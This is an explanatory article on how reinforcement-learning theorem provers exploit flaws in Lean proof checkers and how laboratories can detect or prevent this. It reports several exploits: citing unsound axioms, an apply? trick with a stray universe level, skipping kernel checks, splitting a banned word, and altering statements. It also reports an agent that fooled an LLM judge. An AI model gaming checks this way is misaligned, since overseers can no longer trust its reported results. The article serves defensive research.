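No one has measured how often provers use some other known opportunities to cheat. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic checks flagged 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark of 325 problems. If a problem file declares an axiom, a prover may be able to cite it instead of proving the theorem. An axiom audit of the accepted ProverBench proofs would show whether any model did so.

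For closed models, outsiders can check only what the company releases. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* provides Lean proofs of all 12 problems and a command that runs SafeVerify on them. GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, is one of the project's leads. Anyone can test the final proofs, but the release omits the attempts the system discarded and the rewards it received in training.

Training rewards could contain far more errors than the final scores. In LongCat's training run, 71% of the proofs that compiled under the old reward failed the stricter checks, though some may have contained only harmless changes. Benchmark results can't be used to estimate the error rate on a private set of training problems, because the rate can differ widely between problem sets. In Vamshi and Yang's audit, the same DeepSeek model had no false passes on the miniF2F test set but a false-pass rate of up to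 44% on PutnamBench.

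## How can a training run avoid rewarding these exploits?

A laboratory can correct a published benchmark score by re-checking the proofs and subtracting the false ones. A training run is harder to correct because, by the time anyone finds a wrongly accepted proof, the model has learned from it and may have produced many more like it.

The check also has to be fast. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, a team at EPFL trained a prover with GRPO on 1,024 proofs per step. With 64 Lean processes and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, checking took about 420 of the 1,050 seconds in each step. In the discussion of Rute's *FRO's new verifier*, Jannis Limperg pointed out that the GPUs sit idle during checking, which wastes a lot of money. Stricter checks take longer, so labs have a reason to leave them out.

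### Prevent every exploit, or plan for some?

GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, has argued for both approaches, and recommended in the discussion of Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that labs use the "safest possible proof checking" in training. This would slow training, but fixing the checker after using a lot of computing power would be worse. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend the strictest possible verification for rewards.

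Five days later, GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, doubted that strict checking would be enough. A model that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker, and nobody will be notified when it does. Laboratories should therefore assume their checker has bugs and design the run to reveal them.

Rute questioned whether there would always be bugs. Rute said that if the community did things right, a model could attack only a small amount of heavily inspected code, and other proof systems could recheck the results. GasStationManager replied that some users need to trust more than the kernel, for example to use `native_decide` or to verify programs that people will run. Rute agreed these were fair worries.

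The kernel bugs of 2026 support GasStationManager's position, since even the most carefully inspected code had exploitable faults. But the documented training failures support Rute's, because DeepSeek's and LongCat's models earned rewards through gaps that a lookup by name, an axiom audit and statement matching would have closed. A laboratory should close those gaps first, and most of the measures for detecting unknown faults are easy enough to add as well.

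### A strict check only for proofs that pass a fast one

A proof that doesn't compile needs no further checking. A harness can therefore compile every attempt, send only the ones that compile to a strict checker, and reward only those that pass both checks.

*AXLE* gives measured times for both kinds of check. The last column shows how long one machine would take to check a batch of 1,024 proofs at that rate.

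| Check | Median time per proof | Time for 1,024 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Compile with the Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 8 minutes |
| Compile with AXLE | 1.05 s | 8 minutes |
| Compile in a new Lean process | 5.14 s | 17 minutes |
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 40 minutes |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 2.7 hours |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 10.9 hours |

The strict checkers ran on a larger machine and on different proofs, so their times aren't directly comparable with those in the first three rows. Comparator failed to finish 62 of 1,000 requests within ten minutes.

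A laboratory would need about 94 such machines to check all 1,024 proofs with Comparator in 420 seconds, the time the EPFL team's check took. The number of machines needed for the two-stage design depends on how many proofs pass the first stage. In AXLE's sample, about 6% of the requests were valid, and at that rate six machines would be enough. But the EPFL team trained on problems of moderate difficulty, and in one sample of its training attempts, 64% of those with a Lean verdict were valid. At that rate, the laboratory would need about 60 machines.

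Much of the checking time goes to Mathlib rather than the submission. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that keeping Mathlib loaded saves about 10 seconds per verification. Comparator also rechecks the library's proofs. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* reports 155 seconds for a 7,384-line project, not much more than the median in the table.

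Limperg therefore asked for an option to trust a compiled copy of Mathlib and keep it loaded. Henrik Böving, Comparator's author, described a shortcut that treats theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms, so the checker can skip their proofs. He didn't want to add it to Comparator, because people would no longer know what a pass meant. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name.

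`verify_proof` already makes a similar compromise by trusting that every declaration went through the kernel. On AXLE's 1,000 requests, it never disagreed with Comparator when Comparator finished. This is limited evidence, because the two tools accepted only 58 proofs and the requests came from ordinary users, not from a model rewarded for getting past the tool. With no false acceptances among 58, the true share of false proofs among those `verify_proof` accepts could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

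A strict checker can also reject valid proofs. SafeVerify rejected 7 proofs that both other tools accepted, about 12% of the valid ones. All seven used private helper declarations. Lean includes the module name in the internal names of these declarations, so the names differed between the two compiled files. In training, such rejections would teach a model to avoid private helpers, which are a harmless way to organize a proof.

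Some strict checks add very little time. The EPFL team's pipeline checks that the statement is unchanged and bans words such as `axiom`, and it averaged 0.179 seconds per proof, compared with 0.164 for a Kimina server that only compiled the proofs. However, it compares statements as Lean prints them, so it can miss a redefined plus sign, which prints the same as the ordinary one. The word ban can also be evaded. *AXLE* describes a coding agent's submission that joined "ax" and "iom" while Lean was running, so the banned word never appeared in the file. Comparing the underlying terms and running an axiom audit would close both gaps.

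If even the second stage is too slow, a laboratory can base rewards on the fast check and occasionally run the strict one on a sample, as Rute proposed in the same discussion. Suppose 5% of the accepted proofs are false. A random sample of 50 will include at least one false proof with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Comparator would need about half an hour to check the sample on AXLE's machine, and training could continue while it ran. However, the model will already have received rewards for false proofs by the time the laboratory detects the problem.

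### False statements as canaries

GasStationManager also suggested adding false statements to the training problems as "canaries". If the harness marks one as proved, something is wrong with the harness, even if nobody knows what. A simple canary is the percentage problem `mathd_algebra_10` with the answer changed from 10 to 11.

Suppose an exploit succeeds on one attempt in 1,000. If the model tries 100 false statements 16 times each, it makes 1,600 attempts, and the probability of at least one false pass is

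1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80.

That many attempts would be about a fifth of one of DeepSeek's training rounds, or 2% of the attempts in ten rounds. If the exploit becomes common enough to succeed once in 100 attempts, 160 attempts are enough for the same 80% chance of detecting it.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the exploit works as often on canaries as on other problems. The second assumption is doubtful. DeepSeek's exploit needed a stray universe level, which tends to appear in problems about the sizes of sets. If only 5 of the 100 canaries were about the sizes of sets, the model would have 80 attempts in which the exploit could work, and the chance of detection would fall to about 8%. Canaries should therefore cover the same topics as the rest of the training set.

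Rute noted that theorem-proving competitions already start with a test for unsound provers, but he thought such a test would be harder with language models. A model might try to prove a false statement only when the falsehood isn't obvious. In the DeepSeek case, the false step may have looked like legitimate reasoning.

A better canary looks like an ordinary problem. One example is the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n*, which first fails at *n* = 40, although a model may recognize this famous case. Faulty benchmark problems can also serve as canaries, and the automatic checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues find some by searching for concrete values that disprove a theorem. Before using any canary, the laboratory should prove its negation with a strict checker, because a valid proof of a true statement could set off a false alarm.

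GasStationManager's other version puts both a statement and its negation in the training set. If both pass, the harness must be at fault, and nobody has to know in advance which one is false. Open conjectures can therefore be used, but the test is less sensitive because the model has to "prove" both the statement and its negation. If the true one is too hard to prove legitimately, the test detects the exploit only if it works on both.

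GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model caught by a canary might leave models that had "evolved" to avoid the traps, but wasn't sure whether this was realistic. Restarting training a few times would select for this only weakly. Penalizing passes on canaries during training would be riskier, because the model could learn to avoid the exploit only on canaries. Rewarding those passes would be worse, because it would train the model to use the exploit. It is safest to record the verdicts on canaries and leave those attempts out of the training updates.

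Canaries are a poor defense against altered statements. Suppose the model changes ℝ to ℤ in `mathd_algebra_10`. This makes the original problem easier and earns a false pass, but the canary, which gives the answer as 11, is also false over the integers, so it doesn't expose the change. A stronger alteration, such as adding a contradictory hypothesis, would let the model prove the canary and trigger the alarm. But if the harness can't identify which theorem was proved, neither the alarm nor an axiom audit will reveal the cause. Finding it requires statement matching, which would have rejected the submission anyway.

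### Testing the harness before training

A laboratory can also search its own harness for exploits before the model finds them. Ray tested this method, called fuzzing, on checkers for math answers, structured tool calls and short programs. It automatically generates wrong answers and gives each one to a loose checker and a strict one. Any answer that only the loose checker accepts points to a specific repair.

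In 100 trials with the loose math checker, a search that saw only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts 94 times and within four every time. It never found one with the strict checker. In a simple simulation of training on the math tasks, the loose checker gave an average reward of 0.97, while the strict one judged only 15% of the answers correct. But Ray planted the bugs and supplied a fixed set of answer templates, so these numbers don't show how quickly a prover would find a flaw in a Lean harness.

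*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, reports an exploit from actual reinforcement learning. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong ones. Adding a style check solved the problem. The team also tested its checker on correct answers that had been altered in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) likewise proposes auditing a checker before training against it, based on experiments with synthetic policy rules.

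For testing a Lean harness, a good start would be a collection of invalid submissions that includes a commented-out theorem, a hidden `sorry`, an invented axiom, a contradictory variable and a local instance. The test should also include simulated crashes and timeouts. *AXLE* points to the public test suites of lean4checker, Comparator and SafeVerify for cases that bypass the kernel. The collection also needs valid proofs, including slow ones and ones with helper lemmas, because a harness that rejects everything would pass a test with only invalid submissions.

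Such a test could run again whenever the harness or the Lean version changes, and it would take little compute compared with a training run. But it mostly finds tricks that somebody has already thought of. In April 2025, probably nobody would have thought to test the combination of `apply?` and a stray universe level.

### Signs of trouble during a run

LongCat's pass rate rose sharply around step 80, when its model was exploiting the reward. A sudden rise can also mean the model has learned something useful, so it is a reason to inspect the newly accepted proofs rather than to stop the run automatically.

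Counting the tactics and commands in accepted proofs gives a more specific warning. For example, counting `apply?` in DeepSeek's accepted proofs could have revealed the exploit, since a finished proof rarely needs a search command. Rute worried that a model might disable the kernel too rarely for anyone to notice, but even one accepted proof containing `debug.skipKernelTC` deserves attention.

Regular comparison with a better check can reveal a gradual change. To save time, the EPFL team trained language models to predict Lean's verdict and used the predictions for proofs that Lean hadn't finished checking. This reduced each step from 1,050 to 720 seconds. The team tracked how often the predictor accepted an invalid proof:

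| Training step | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17.8% |
| 125 | 25.7% |
| 250 | 28.9% |

Two simpler predictors reached 74.1% and 99.6% by step 250, which the team considers consistent with reward hacking. The main predictor's decline was not visible in the final benchmark score. The prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems on the first attempt, almost the same as the 62.4% when trained with Lean's verdicts alone. Lean still supplied about 43% of the rewards in the mixed run, which may have limited the damage.

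A language model can also read accepted proofs and flag suspicious ones. In May 2025, GasStationManager showed DeepSeek's false `apply?` proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without giving them access to Lean. Both flagged the `apply?` line, but Thomas Zhu found that o3 had also invented several errors and that Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Both models then wrongly rejected DeepSeek's valid proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221`. Two proofs are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models may do better. A training run could use such a model to choose which proofs get a strict check, without letting it decide the reward.

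### Cleaning the data and updating Lean

Repairing the harness doesn't undo what the model has learned from an exploit, so the LongCat team also went back to an earlier version of its model. A laboratory that uses expert iteration must also remove the false proofs from its stored training examples, or the next model will learn the exploit from them.

Running every stored proof through a strict checker is more thorough than searching for a known pattern, which is quick but may miss variations. At the rates measured in *AXLE*, checking 100,000 proofs on one machine would take about 2.7 days with `verify_proof` and about 11 days with SafeVerify. Rechecking is possible only if the laboratory has kept the complete submissions, the posed statements and the Lean version.

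Updating Lean removes known bugs but can also change the verdicts on stored proofs. The EPFL team checked 23,092 proof attempts in a release candidate of Lean 4.9.0 and again in Lean 4.15.0. The verdicts agreed in 98.9% of cases, and 247 of the 259 that changed went from valid to invalid. Some of these proofs may have failed because the library changed, and others may have been false passes that the newer version exposed.

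The larger task is re-verifying the team's 4.84 million training programs for a new version. That would take one machine between 10 days and about two months, depending on which of the team's measured speeds applies. This helps explain why teams keep using old versions. *Compile to Compress*, a prover paper from April 2026, still uses the version supplied with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, almost a year after the `apply?` bug became public.

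### What prover papers report

Published descriptions of these checks vary greatly. *Ax-Prover* (2025) counts a proof as correct in its main comparison if it compiles and contains no `sorry`. This rule, used for evaluation rather than as a training reward, doesn't mention axioms or changed statements.

The main text of *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* reports that the reward came from Lean through a REPL. It compares time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and finds that 15 worked best overall. It doesn't describe an axiom audit or a statement check, though the harness may have included them.

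The EPFL team gives much more detail, including which words it bans, how it matches statements and that its filter allows `native_decide` and new tactics. Readers can use this to work out which exploits might get through. The LongCat team goes further by publishing the exploits its own model found and the effect of repairing the reward.

Vamshi and Yang applied their axiom audit to the reported results but not to the verdicts that guided their search. A training run that did the same would report a correct final score, but it would still have rewarded the model for false proofs.

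Canaries seem to still be only a forum proposal, with no published results on how well they work in prover training. A lab could test them by leaving a known loophole in a training run and recording whether the canaries, the tactic counts or the rising pass rate revealed it first.
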